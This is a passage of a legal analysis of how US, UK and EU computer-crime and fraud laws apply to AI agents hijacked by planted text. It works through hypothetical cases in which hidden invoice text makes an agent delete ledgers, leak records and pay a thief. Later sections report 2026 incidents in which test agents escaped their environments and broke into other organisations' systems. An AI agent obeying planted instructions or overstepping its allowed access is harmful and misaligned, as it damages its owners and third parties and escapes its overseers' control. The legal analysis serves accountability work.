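Calo and colleagues applied the CFAA to hypothetical attacks that trick a machine without breaking into it. Four of their scenarios are relevant to the transmission offence.

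| Scenario | Argument for liability | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| A violent man hides a sound in a television advert, and his former partner's voice assistant publishes her location | The sound is a command transmitted to her device | It uses voice control, an authorised feature, and the harm is to her, not the device |
| The founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and a car misses one and crashes | The sign transmits false information to the car | Calling a changed view of the street a transmission is a stretch, and the car's detector is undamaged |
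| A shoplifter wears make-up that makes facial recognition cameras see someone else | The make-up sends the cameras false information | People have a right to put make-up on their own faces |
| Teenagers teach a credit-scoring model that skateboarders avoid risk, and one of them gets a loan and defaults | They planted a hidden flaw in the model | They rated pictures as the lender had invited them to do |

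They consider the arguments on each side about equally strong for the advert and the stop sign. In those two scenarios, the CFAA would almost certainly apply if the attacker had caused the same harm by breaking into the device and altering it. They worry that a court that convicted the founder would struggle to acquit people who use make-up to avoid surveillance, since both supply false information to a camera.

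The statute's damage requirement calls for an impairment of data or a system. Physical injury can increase the sentence or allow a civil suit, but it doesn't meet that requirement, so the argument for liability in the advert scenario is also wrong to count physical harm to the woman as damage. A car that misreads a sign, for example, may injure someone while its computer remains intact.

Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report on a July 2022 workshop of security, AI and legal specialists. They observe that many attacks on AI involve no unauthorised access, but that the CFAA's damage provision does not require it. Still, they think altering a stop sign would be difficult to prosecute under the CFAA and fairly easy to prosecute as endangerment. They advise against new laws on hacking AI, because such laws could be too broad and other offences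 already cover most malicious attacks.

The definition of damage offers a way to distinguish these cases. Make-up that causes a false match leaves the camera system and its data unchanged. If a robot read a written command on a sign and erased its owner's files, the loss of the files would clearly be damage. A court would still have to decide whether displaying the sign was a transmission, a term that fits an email much more naturally.

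### What agents have changed

These analyses relied on assumptions that no longer hold for AI agents. In 2018, Calo and colleagues could describe most attacks on machine learning as academic demonstrations, and the most powerful attacks required detailed knowledge of the target model. An attacker can now write an instruction in plain English, like the file-deletion commands that Google found on the public web.

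An attack can also now cause the kind of damage the statute describes, because an agent may have permission to alter files. When a sticker made a classifier mislabel a road sign, any harm came later. The workshop's advice to leave the law alone therefore looks sound for deleted data, but less so for leaks and payments, which depend on other offences.

Calo and colleagues also feared that the CFAA would discourage researchers from testing AI systems. But section 1030(a)(5)(A) threatens researchers less than the access offences do, because someone who plants a harmless test phrase to see whether an agent repeats it does not intend any damage.

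### The invoice case

The hidden text makes the agent do three things, but only one clearly counts as damage. To sue, the firm must usually also show at least $5,000 in "loss", a separate term from damage. Loss includes response and restoration costs, but it includes lost revenue and other consequential damages only if they result from an interruption of service.

| What the agent does | Is it damage? | Does the cost count as loss? |
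|---|---|---|
| Deletes ledgers | Yes, the data is no longer available | Yes, the $12,000 is a restoration cost |
| Sends out customer records | Probably not, because the records remain intact | Uncertain for much of the $240,000 |
| Pays the thief | Probably not by itself | Probably not, for the $48,000 |

The leak falls outside the definition because it does not mention confidentiality. The omission seems deliberate because the CFAA's extortion offence, section 1030(a)(7), refers to impairing the confidentiality of information. The payment also falls outside the definition, since it transfers money without impairing data. The firm would have a stronger case if the agent also changed a genuine supplier's bank details in the firm's records, because that would corrupt stored data. Otherwise, fraud charges fit the payment better.

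The $12,000 restoration cost exceeds the $5,000 threshold, but the firm needs evidence of the amount. In *Umeti*, a company representative described three months of work that included new software, two new laptops and contacting every customer, but nobody gave a figure for the cost. The Fourth Circuit called any estimate guesswork and reversed the finding that losses had reached $5,000. This reduced the maximum sentence on that count from ten years to one.

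The same ruling makes it difficult to count the stolen $48,000 as a loss. The representative believed that about $1.7 million had gone to other bank accounts, and prosecutors argued that such diverted funds were a "reasonable cost" to the victims. The court instead treated the money as lost revenue, which counts only if it results from an interruption of service, and the government had not argued that it did. In the invoice case, the payment goes out because the agent obeys the thief, not because of any interruption caused by the deleted ledgers.

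Once the $12,000 gets the firm past the threshold, the statute allows it to seek compensatory damages, which in this type of case means economic damages. The firm could also argue that these include the stolen money, since theft is an economic harm. But the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the definitions of damage and loss specify what a civil plaintiff can recover, in a passage McCarthy quotes in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm*. The thief could also argue that the relevant offence was the deletion of the ledgers, which did not cause the payment.

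Some of the $240,000 spent on the leak may count as loss. In *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen* (2026), the Tenth Circuit accepted as loss the cost of investigating how a competitor got into a company's sales data, even though the company alleged no technological harm. The court would exclude the cost of finding out how the competitor later used the data, because that is a business harm. The Ninth Circuit, however, has read *Van Buren* as requiring technological harm. McCarthy warns that the Tenth Circuit's approach makes the $5,000 threshold almost meaningless, since any company can hire an investigator.

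The deleted ledgers are a technological harm, so the firm should be able to count the cost of investigating the deletion under either approach. It is less certain that the firm can count the cost of helping customers. In *Umeti*, the Fourth Circuit discussed contact with customers as part of the response costs, but did not have to decide whether each item qualified. The firm must also have incurred the cost in responding to an offence, so if the leak violates only the access provisions, the firm may need to prove that violation too.

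### The household case

The transmission offence fits the household case better than the access offences discussed earlier, because it doesn't require the attacker to obtain information or money. Erasing the family's photographs makes data unavailable, which is damage regardless of their value. The overheating is more like the altered stop sign, since the heating controls may have worked as designed. But if the same planted text caused both harms, erasing the photographs would satisfy the damage requirement.

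The burn also means the family could sue without showing $5,000 in losses, because physical injury is an alternative to that threshold. It also removes the limit to economic damages that applies when financial loss is the only ground for suing, which could matter for photographs with almost no market value. The burned resident would still have to show that they personally suffered "damage or loss", and a court might not accept medical bills as either. In a prosecution, the maximum sentence rises to 20 years if the attacker attempted to cause serious bodily injury, or caused it knowingly or recklessly.

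## Interference and fraud offences that need no break-in

British and European laws on computer interference are worded more broadly than the CFAA's transmission offence and can apply to someone who only sends data. Fraud offences are broader still, because they concern how a person obtains money and do not require damage to a computer. This makes fraud the natural charge for the $48,000 payment in the invoice case. However, fraud traditionally meant deceiving a human being, and nobody at the firm reads the hidden text.

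### Unauthorised acts under UK law

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised. The person must also intend to impair a computer or program, hinder access to data or make data less reliable, or be reckless about doing so. The offence also covers causing such an act. The person need not have a particular computer in mind, which helps a prosecutor if the attacker planted manipulative text on a web page for any agent to load.

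Under section 17, an act is unauthorised if the person doing it has no right to decide whether it may be done and no consent from anyone who has that right. A firm that accepts email must be consenting to receive some messages, and the main authority on the extent of that consent is the High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006).

After losing his job at the insurer Domestic & General at 16, David Lennon used a program called Avalanche to send the company about half a million emails, most of them apparently from its human resources manager. At the time, section 3 covered unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, and each email modified the server by adding data to it. Lennon argued that the company had authorised the changes, since an email server exists to receive emails. A district judge dismissed the charge.

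The High Court reversed that decision. Mr Justice Jack accepted that the owner of an email server ordinarily consents to receiving emails, but held that the company's consent did not cover emails Lennon sent to disrupt its system rather than to communicate with it. He compared the company to a householder, who consents to visitors walking up the path to the door but not to a burglar doing so, or to having the letter box choked with rubbish. He suggested testing consent by asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked the company for permission. Lennon later pleaded guilty and received a curfew, according to Pinsent Masons' *denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

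The thief in the invoice case would fail Jack's test, because no firm would agree to receive an invoice containing instructions for its agent to delete the ledgers. The thief could reply that a single email does not overwhelm anything. Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, relied on the quantity and speed of Lennon's emails, and thought that a recipient may well consent to messages it merely doesn't want. But he was describing emails that do not "overwhelm or otherwise harm the server", and an email that gets files deleted hardly fits that description. If the thief also poses as a real supplier, the prosecution could add that Jack thought the company had not implicitly consented to malicious emails sent under a false name, though he left open what would happen if someone sent one as a joke.

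The sender's purpose therefore matters much more in England than under the CFAA's access offences. After *Van Buren*, purpose is irrelevant to those offences, which did not cover the union's flood of emails in *Pulte Homes*.

LCCSA's *In the Media*, a page from a London association of criminal solicitors, describes how Parliament widened section 3 shortly after the ruling. The section now requires an unauthorised act rather than a modification, and the act need not cause any impairment if the person intended impairment or was reckless about it. Planting text that every agent ignores could therefore be a completed offence in England, whereas under the CFAA it would at most be an attempt. Recklessness also covers a thief who asks the agent only for money but knows that it may wreck files while getting it.

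Section 1 of the same Act fits the leaked records better than section 3, which does not fit because copying the records leaves them intact. Section 1 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, someone secures access by having the data output from the computer that holds it. Making the firm's system send out the records comes close to that wording. As with California's phrase about causing access, the prosecutor can avoid much of the argument about whether the thief ever entered the system.

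### The EU and Budapest Convention offences

The Budapest Convention is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. It requires the roughly 80 countries that have joined, including the United States and the United Kingdom, to have certain offences in their own criminal law. EU Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems imposes similar duties on member states, so a prosecutor in France or Spain would charge a national offence that reflects these requirements.

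Both texts separate interference with a system from interference with data. System interference means seriously hindering a computer system's functioning, and inputting data is the first method listed. Data interference means damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data. The person must act intentionally and "without right", which the Directive defines to include anything the owner has not authorised.

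| Offence | What the attacker does | Required result | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Impaired integrity or availability of data or a system | Intends the damage |
| UK, section 3 | Does or causes an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | None | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends or is reckless about impairment |
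| EU system interference, Article 4 | Inputs, transmits, deletes or alters data, among other methods | Serious hindrance or interruption of the system | Acts intentionally |
| EU data interference, Article 5 | Deletes, damages, alters or suppresses data, or makes it inaccessible | The change to the data, or its loss | Acts intentionally |

"Inputting" describes planted text better than any word in the CFAA. It avoids the dispute over whether plain English counts as a command, and the question of whether a web page transmits anything. But the word appears only in the system offence, which also requires a serious hindrance. An agent that pays one false invoice and then keeps working has not stopped functioning, so the offence fits an attack that jams the agent or shuts it down.

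The offence of data interference fits the deleted ledgers because its text, which does not mention input, leaves the method open. A defendant could say that the agent did the deleting. The Directive also requires states to punish incitement and aiding, but those rules suit cases where another person commits the offence. A simpler answer is that a person who uses someone else's software to delete files has still deleted them, just as the author of a virus has.

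Neither instrument solves the problem of the leak. The Directive's offence of illegal access applies where someone gains access by infringing a security measure, which raises the American question of whether the thief went through a gate. The Directive also lets states exclude minor cases. In the household case, a prosecutor would have to explain why a leak of family photographs with no market value is not minor.

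### Whether a machine can be deceived

An English judge wrote in 1903 that to deceive is to induce a man to believe that something false is true. Under that well-known definition, a person who feeds a worthless disc into a vending machine may be a thief but has not deceived anybody. An attacker who fools an AI agent could likewise argue that they have not deceived anybody.

The US wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, covers schemes to get money or property by false pretences that use a wire communication, such as an email, across a state or national border. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The falsehood must be material, which the Supreme Court described in *Neder v. United States* (1999) as having a natural tendency to influence, or being capable of influencing, the decision-maker it addresses. The statute does not specify whether the decision-maker can be software.

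In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a case about a hacker who traded on stolen company news, the federal appeals court in New York considered it plainly deceptive to lie about one's identity to get into a system, but was unsure whether exploiting a weakness in code was deception or simply theft. Planted text resembles both, since it exploits a weakness in the model, often by posing as an instruction from someone with authority. *Dorozhko* concerned securities law, however, not wire fraud.

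The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false representations made to machines. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending it to cause a gain or a loss. Section 2(5) includes representations submitted to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", with or without human involvement. An accounts agent that opens emails is clearly such a system. The Act does not require anyone to believe the representation.

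Other laws don't require deception. Article 8 of the Budapest Convention covers causing someone a loss of property by inputting or altering data, or by interfering with a computer system, with dishonest intent to gain from it without right. A 2019 EU directive on payment fraud has a similar offence, which expressly includes causing a transfer of money. Both offences fit the invoice case well, since the thief inputs text and the firm loses $48,000.

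Germany created the offence of computer fraud, § 263a of the Criminal Code, in 1986 because ordinary fraud required a person to be misled. The offence covers people who cause a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, for instance by using incorrect data or interfering in some other unauthorised way. German courts have often limited it by asking whether the same conduct would have deceived a person in the machine's place. This test is hard to apply to hidden text, because a clerk who could see an order to pay a stranger would probably be suspicious but might well obey if it appeared to come from the finance director.

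### Outwitting automated systems

Courts have more experience with people who used odd but acceptable inputs to make money from a trading program. In Norway, two day traders worked out how a program run by Timber Hill, part of the American broker Interactive Brokers, adjusted its prices for thinly traded shares. Small trades moved the program's price about as much as large ones, so the traders could nudge the price and then make a larger trade on better terms. A trial court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but the Supreme Court acquitted both in 2012. Their orders were genuine offers and did not force the program to respond as it did.

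In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of a token on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that runs automatically. He then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million, which prosecutors say he never meant to repay. A jury convicted him in 2024, but the next year Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and set aside the two commodities convictions.

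The judge found no false statement, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and no evidence showed that its "borrow" button carried a duty to repay. Eisenberg had not misdescribed his collateral, because the platform measured its value itself. However, the court did not treat Mango's design as relevant to his alleged manipulation of prices on other platforms, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025).

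Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that "borrow" implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. They also compare the platform's algorithm to the software that banks use to approve loans, and note that people could pause or change it. If the appeal court accepts that comparison, it will be much easier to treat false statements to an AI agent as fraud. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

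In *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*, prosecutors could at least point to some false data. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno had targeted trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain, in April 2023. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes the scheme:

1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, which led the bots to bundle their own trades around them in a proposed block.
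2. A relay, software that passes proposed blocks along, was supposed to keep the contents hidden until a validator had signed a summary of the block.
3. The brothers, acting as validator, signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents.
4. The brothers substituted their own transactions and took about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds.

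The prosecution also argued that the bait was a deceptive promise, because the brothers switched a purchase to a sale. DL News' *MEV bros point to Eisenberg acquittal in high-stakes hearing* reports their lawyer's reply that the bait made no promise about the order of transactions. A jury could not agree in 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on all charges, having found no material misrepresentation. She wrote that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

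This acquittal is almost certainly final, unlike Eisenberg's. When a judge acquits after a jury has convicted, an appeal court can restore the jury's verdict. But the brothers' jury never reached a verdict, and under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the ban on trying someone twice prevents an appeal in that situation. Clarke expressly left open whether the conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not charged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

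In another Manhattan case from the same autumn, a jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant over the theft of more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports. Before the trial he had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. The main charge was computer fraud, and his lawyers told the jury that the exchange had suffered no damage, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. A jury gives no reasons, so the verdict does not settle either point of law, but it makes it hard to read the two acquittals as a general licence to exploit software.

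### Whether hidden instructions defeat the defence

These defendants all argued that the software did what its makers built it to do and that using it that way deceives nobody. A thief who plants text could similarly argue that a language model continues whatever text it receives and that the agent's builder gave the agent the power to make payments.

The argument depends on how one describes the agent's job. On a blockchain platform, the code may be the only statement of what users can do. The accounts agent, by contrast, has a purpose outside its code, which is to pay what the firm owes, and the hidden text works only by diverting the agent from that purpose. A bookkeeper who obeys a payment slip is also doing an ordinary part of the job, but few people would accept that as a defence from someone who forged the manager's signature on the slip.

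The agent also processes the thief's hidden text and pays because of it, whereas the relay in *Peraire-Bueno* never examined the false fields. Clarke's reasoning may help a prosecutor here. She considered how a piece of software behaved as the recipient, which suggests that a lie could be material if software did act on it. She didn't have to decide that, so it is only an inference.

Identifying the lie is harder, because an order to pay $48,000 to a certain account is a command, and a command is neither true nor false. In the invoice case, the prosecutor can point to the false claim that the firm owes money. If a genuine supplier sent a correct invoice with an extra payment order hidden in it, the prosecutor would have to argue that the order falsely implies approval by someone at the firm. Section 2(5) of the UK Act allows for this argument, since it includes anything that implies a representation.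 American courts also recognise implied falsehoods, but *Eisenberg* shows how closely a judge may examine the meaning of an input to a machine.

Hiding the text is strong evidence of dishonesty, though it does not by itself make the text false. Together with the false debt, it should be enough to defeat the defence in the invoice case.

The defence is much stronger for someone who bargains openly with an agent. Suppose a seller discovers that a company's buying agent always raises its offer after three refusals, and refuses three times. The seller has not lied or hidden anything, so the seller's position resembles that of the Norwegian traders. A web page that openly urges shopping agents to choose its product is also closer to advertising than to fraud, if its claims are true.

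For the thief, the most suitable charges would be as follows.

| Harm in the invoice case | United States | United Kingdom | EU pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 payment | Wire fraud | Fraud by false representation | Computer-related fraud |
| Leaked records | CFAA access offence, with the difficulty over who did the accessing | Unauthorised access, section 1 | Illegal access, if the thief infringed a security measure |
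| Deleted ledgers | CFAA transmission offence | Unauthorised act, section 3 | Data interference |

Wire fraud might also cover the leak, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a business's confidential information can be its property. Fraud charges would not fit the household case, because the attacker gains nothing and makes no claim to money. The erased photographs fall under the interference offences. Prosecutors could charge the burn under ordinary offences of causing injury, which do not depend on how the attacker controlled the heating.

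### Hidden text in a court filing

An American court has already punished someone for planting instructions for AI, though not under any of these offences. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group added instructions in tiny white text to two court filings, directing any AI model that reviewed a filing to produce output that agreed with the filing. A court worker found the hidden text after noticing that the spacing looked different from the plaintiff's earlier documents.

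SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reported in August that the judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically. The case is believed to be the first of its kind in the United States.

Courts have long had power to control their own proceedings and discipline the people who take part in them. A judge using that power can punish an attempt to corrupt a decision without finding that the person accessed a computer or damaged data, and whether or not the court used AI to review filings. A hacking charge would have raised all of those questions and required a prosecutor. The plaintiff was entitled to file documents, and neither report describes any AI system acting on the text.

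The sanction is good evidence that a judge will see hidden instructions as dishonest, but very weak evidence about hacking law. It also doesn't help the firm in the invoice case, because the thief is not a party to any lawsuit and has no filing rights to lose.

### Attackers who cannot be reached

The court knew who had submitted the filing, but a firm with a hijacked agent may have only a throwaway email address and the details of an account emptied within hours. Planted text also leaves less of a trail than a break-in, because the attacker never logs in. For example, the text may be an anonymous comment on a website whose owner knows nothing about it.

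A victim can start a civil case before learning the attacker's name. American courts often allow suits against a "John Doe", and the claimant can then demand records from banks and email providers. In *CMOC v Persons Unknown* (2018), the English High Court froze the worldwide assets of unidentified fraudsters who had used a company's email to send false payment instructions, and later gave judgment against them. Freezing orders are useful mainly while a bank still holds the money. They are also expensive, and a firm that lost $48,000 might spend much of that on lawyers.

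If the attacker is abroad, police need help from another country. The Budapest Convention provides for extradition and evidence sharing, but Russia and China have not joined it, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. A prosecutor who secures a conviction can ask for restitution, an order that the offender repay the victim, but offenders often have no money left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that offenders owed $110 billion in federal restitution at the end of the 2016 financial year, and that prosecutors had classed $100 billion of it as uncollectible because the offenders could not pay.

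## Whether the maker or owner of a hijacked agent can be guilty of hacking

A victim who cannot pursue the attacker may seek compensation from the agent's owner and the companies that built it. If the agent broke into someone else's computer, the owner and those companies could also face criminal charges. Suppose, in a variation on the invoice case, that the hidden text makes the firm's agent break into a supplier's server and copy confidential price lists.

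In the original case, the thief could argue that the agent had permission to open the customer records. That argument fails here because neither the agent nor anyone at the firm has a right to enter the supplier's server. The difficulty is identifying who "intentionally accesses" the server, as section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA requires. The candidates are the thief, the employee who gave the agent its task, the firm, the integrator and the model vendor.

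No American court appears to have decided, in a reported case, whether the maker or owner of a hijacked agent can be guilty of hacking. The closest ruling is the Ninth Circuit's in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerned a shopping agent that did what its users wanted.

### How Perplexity's agent reached Amazon

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it objected again afterwards. Perplexity also chose not to have Comet send websites a label showing that an AI agent was active. Such a label would have let Amazon block the agent.

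Much of the case depended on which computers communicated with each other:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer. It requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

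Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502 of California's Penal Code. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store during the lawsuit. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Her ruling followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through willing users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

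McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, calls the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The order did not consider whether an agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant who borrows someone's password. McCarthy accepts that Amazon has real interests in account security and fraud prevention, but thinks the order would let platforms block any software they dislike.

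### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as one that no court had decided before. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026), writing for the three-judge panel, starts from the statute's word "whoever", which means a person, including a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot itself commit the offence.

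The panel therefore asked whether Perplexity had used this tool to gain entry to Amazon's servers, and decided that the user had, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not amount to access by Perplexity. *Power Ventures* was not decisive, because the court there had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook. The claim under section 502 failed for the same reason. Even if California defines access more broadly, the panel thought liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

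The panel found support in the rule of lenity, which resolves genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applies even in civil CFAA cases because the same words define the crime. The panel also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant created security risks, but the panel found the evidence weak. Perplexity said that it had addressed the risks and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one example involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon. The panel considered this evidence when deciding whether Amazon needed an injunction, not when interpreting "access". It therefore did not find that agents are hard to hijack.

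Smith also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of civil law that includes negligence, and whether a company might control an agent closely enough to gain entry through it. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The panel's ruling, which sent the case back to the trial court, therefore stands.

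The digital rights group EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which had both filed briefs against Amazon's position, welcomed the decision. The Knight Institute called it a win for user control. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thought the court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman was more doubtful. He expects courts to examine exactly what each supplier does to help its users, and to treat a supplier as the one acting if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He also asks what the ruling means for users, since the panel said they were the ones who accessed Amazon.

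### Applying the decision to a hijacked agent

In *Perplexity*, the person using the tool wanted the access. But when planted text sends the firm's agent into the supplier's server, the employee who started the agent only wanted some invoices processed.

A court that applied the ruling mechanically might say that the employee or the firm accessed the server, because the agent was working for them. They would still not be guilty, because the offence requires intentional access, and an employee who did not know about the intrusion did not intend it. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the access offence in 1986 to exclude people who enter a computer by mistake or through carelessness.

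It makes more sense to say that the thief used the agent, since the thief wanted to get into the server and chose words that would make the agent do it. Federal law also punishes people who cause an offence through an innocent intermediary. The thief could reply that Perplexity also sent instructions to software on someone else's computer, which the panel held was not access. But Perplexity was doing what its user had asked, and the thief was overriding the user's request.

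The case is harder if the supplier has given the firm a login and the hijacked agent uses it. Kerr (2026) recommended an agency test for shared passwords in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a Reason magazine post published about six weeks before the ruling. Under this test, someone who borrows a password has the account holder's authorisation only while acting on the account holder's behalf. Kerr compares this to a case in which an employee received a house key to feed the owner's pets and later used it for another reason. The court held that this was trespass.

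Under Kerr's test, authorisation depends on whom someone is acting for, so the agent would lose the firm's authorisation once it began working for the thief. A defendant would object that *Van Buren* made the purpose of access irrelevant, but whom someone acts for is a different question from why an authorised person uses their own access. The test would help show that the access was unauthorised, but a prosecutor would still have to show who accessed the server.

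The probable answers under section 1030(a)(2), when only the thief knows about the planted text, are as follows.

| Party | Did it access the supplier's server? | Did it intend to? |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Probably, by using the agent as a tool | Yes |
| Employee who gave the task | Arguably, by starting the agent | No |
| Firm that deployed the agent | Arguably, because the agent was working for it | No |
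| Integrator | Unlikely if it only supplied the software, but more likely if the agent runs on its servers | No |
| Model vendor | Unlikely if its servers only process text and return commands | No |

Comet ran on the user's own computer, which supports the argument that only the user gained entry. That argument is weaker for agents that operate a browser on the supplier's servers, because those servers connect directly to other people's websites. The supplier would still lack intent, however.

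### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during security evaluations. These incidents raise the question of when an operator is guilty of an intrusion it did not order. They have no bearing on an attacker's liability, because no outsider manipulated the models.

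Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) observe in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They suggest that a company could be reckless under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage, if it deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards but leaves the model some connection to outside networks.

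This argument has a gap, because the provision requires the access to be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. An operator who carelessly let an agent break in would therefore not violate the provision, however serious the damage.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite support liability for access that someone deliberately set in motion, but neither extends it to access that person never wanted. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim to proceed that a carmaker's remote software update had damaged a vehicle's system. Morris wrote his program to enter other computers, and Porsche meant to reach the cars, though neither intended the damage.

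The Justice Department may still bring more cases, because an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to gain illegal access. The order cannot remove the requirement of intent, because only Congress can change the offence.

British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act offences require the offender to know that the access or act is unauthorised, so a firm that doesn't know its agent has entered the supplier's server would not commit them, even if it had been reckless. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence.

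### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. LASST seeks court orders against further intrusions, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

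*Perplexity* helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. The panel found that the users accessed Amazon, but no customer gave OpenAI's test agents their task. If an agent is a tool, the obvious user here was OpenAI. California courts also do not have to follow a federal court's interpretation of a California statute.

OpenAI has a better argument about what it knew. By its own account, it learned of the 10 and 11 July attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The complaint alleges that the agents had escaped their test environment before the attack, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later. LASST would have to persuade the court that knowing about these earlier escapes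 was enough.

The complaint also cites records of the agents' reasoning, some of which described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Those records may help show what happened, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew. If the agent is only a tool, its output does not become the company's knowledge until an employee reads it.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This removes one excuse, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The section would be less useful against the owner of a hijacked agent, because the owner would blame the criminal who planted the text, not the agent's autonomy.

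The case may end without settling any of this, because LASST is not the company whose systems the agents entered. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show that it was injured itself. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and others about the incident. The state's Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that diverted staff time can satisfy this requirement, but OpenAI can dispute whether it does here.

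California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI's testing practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. He also alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Bonta's claims do not require proof that OpenAI intentionally accessed anyone's computer, which is the main difficulty in LASST's case.

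### When the operator knows

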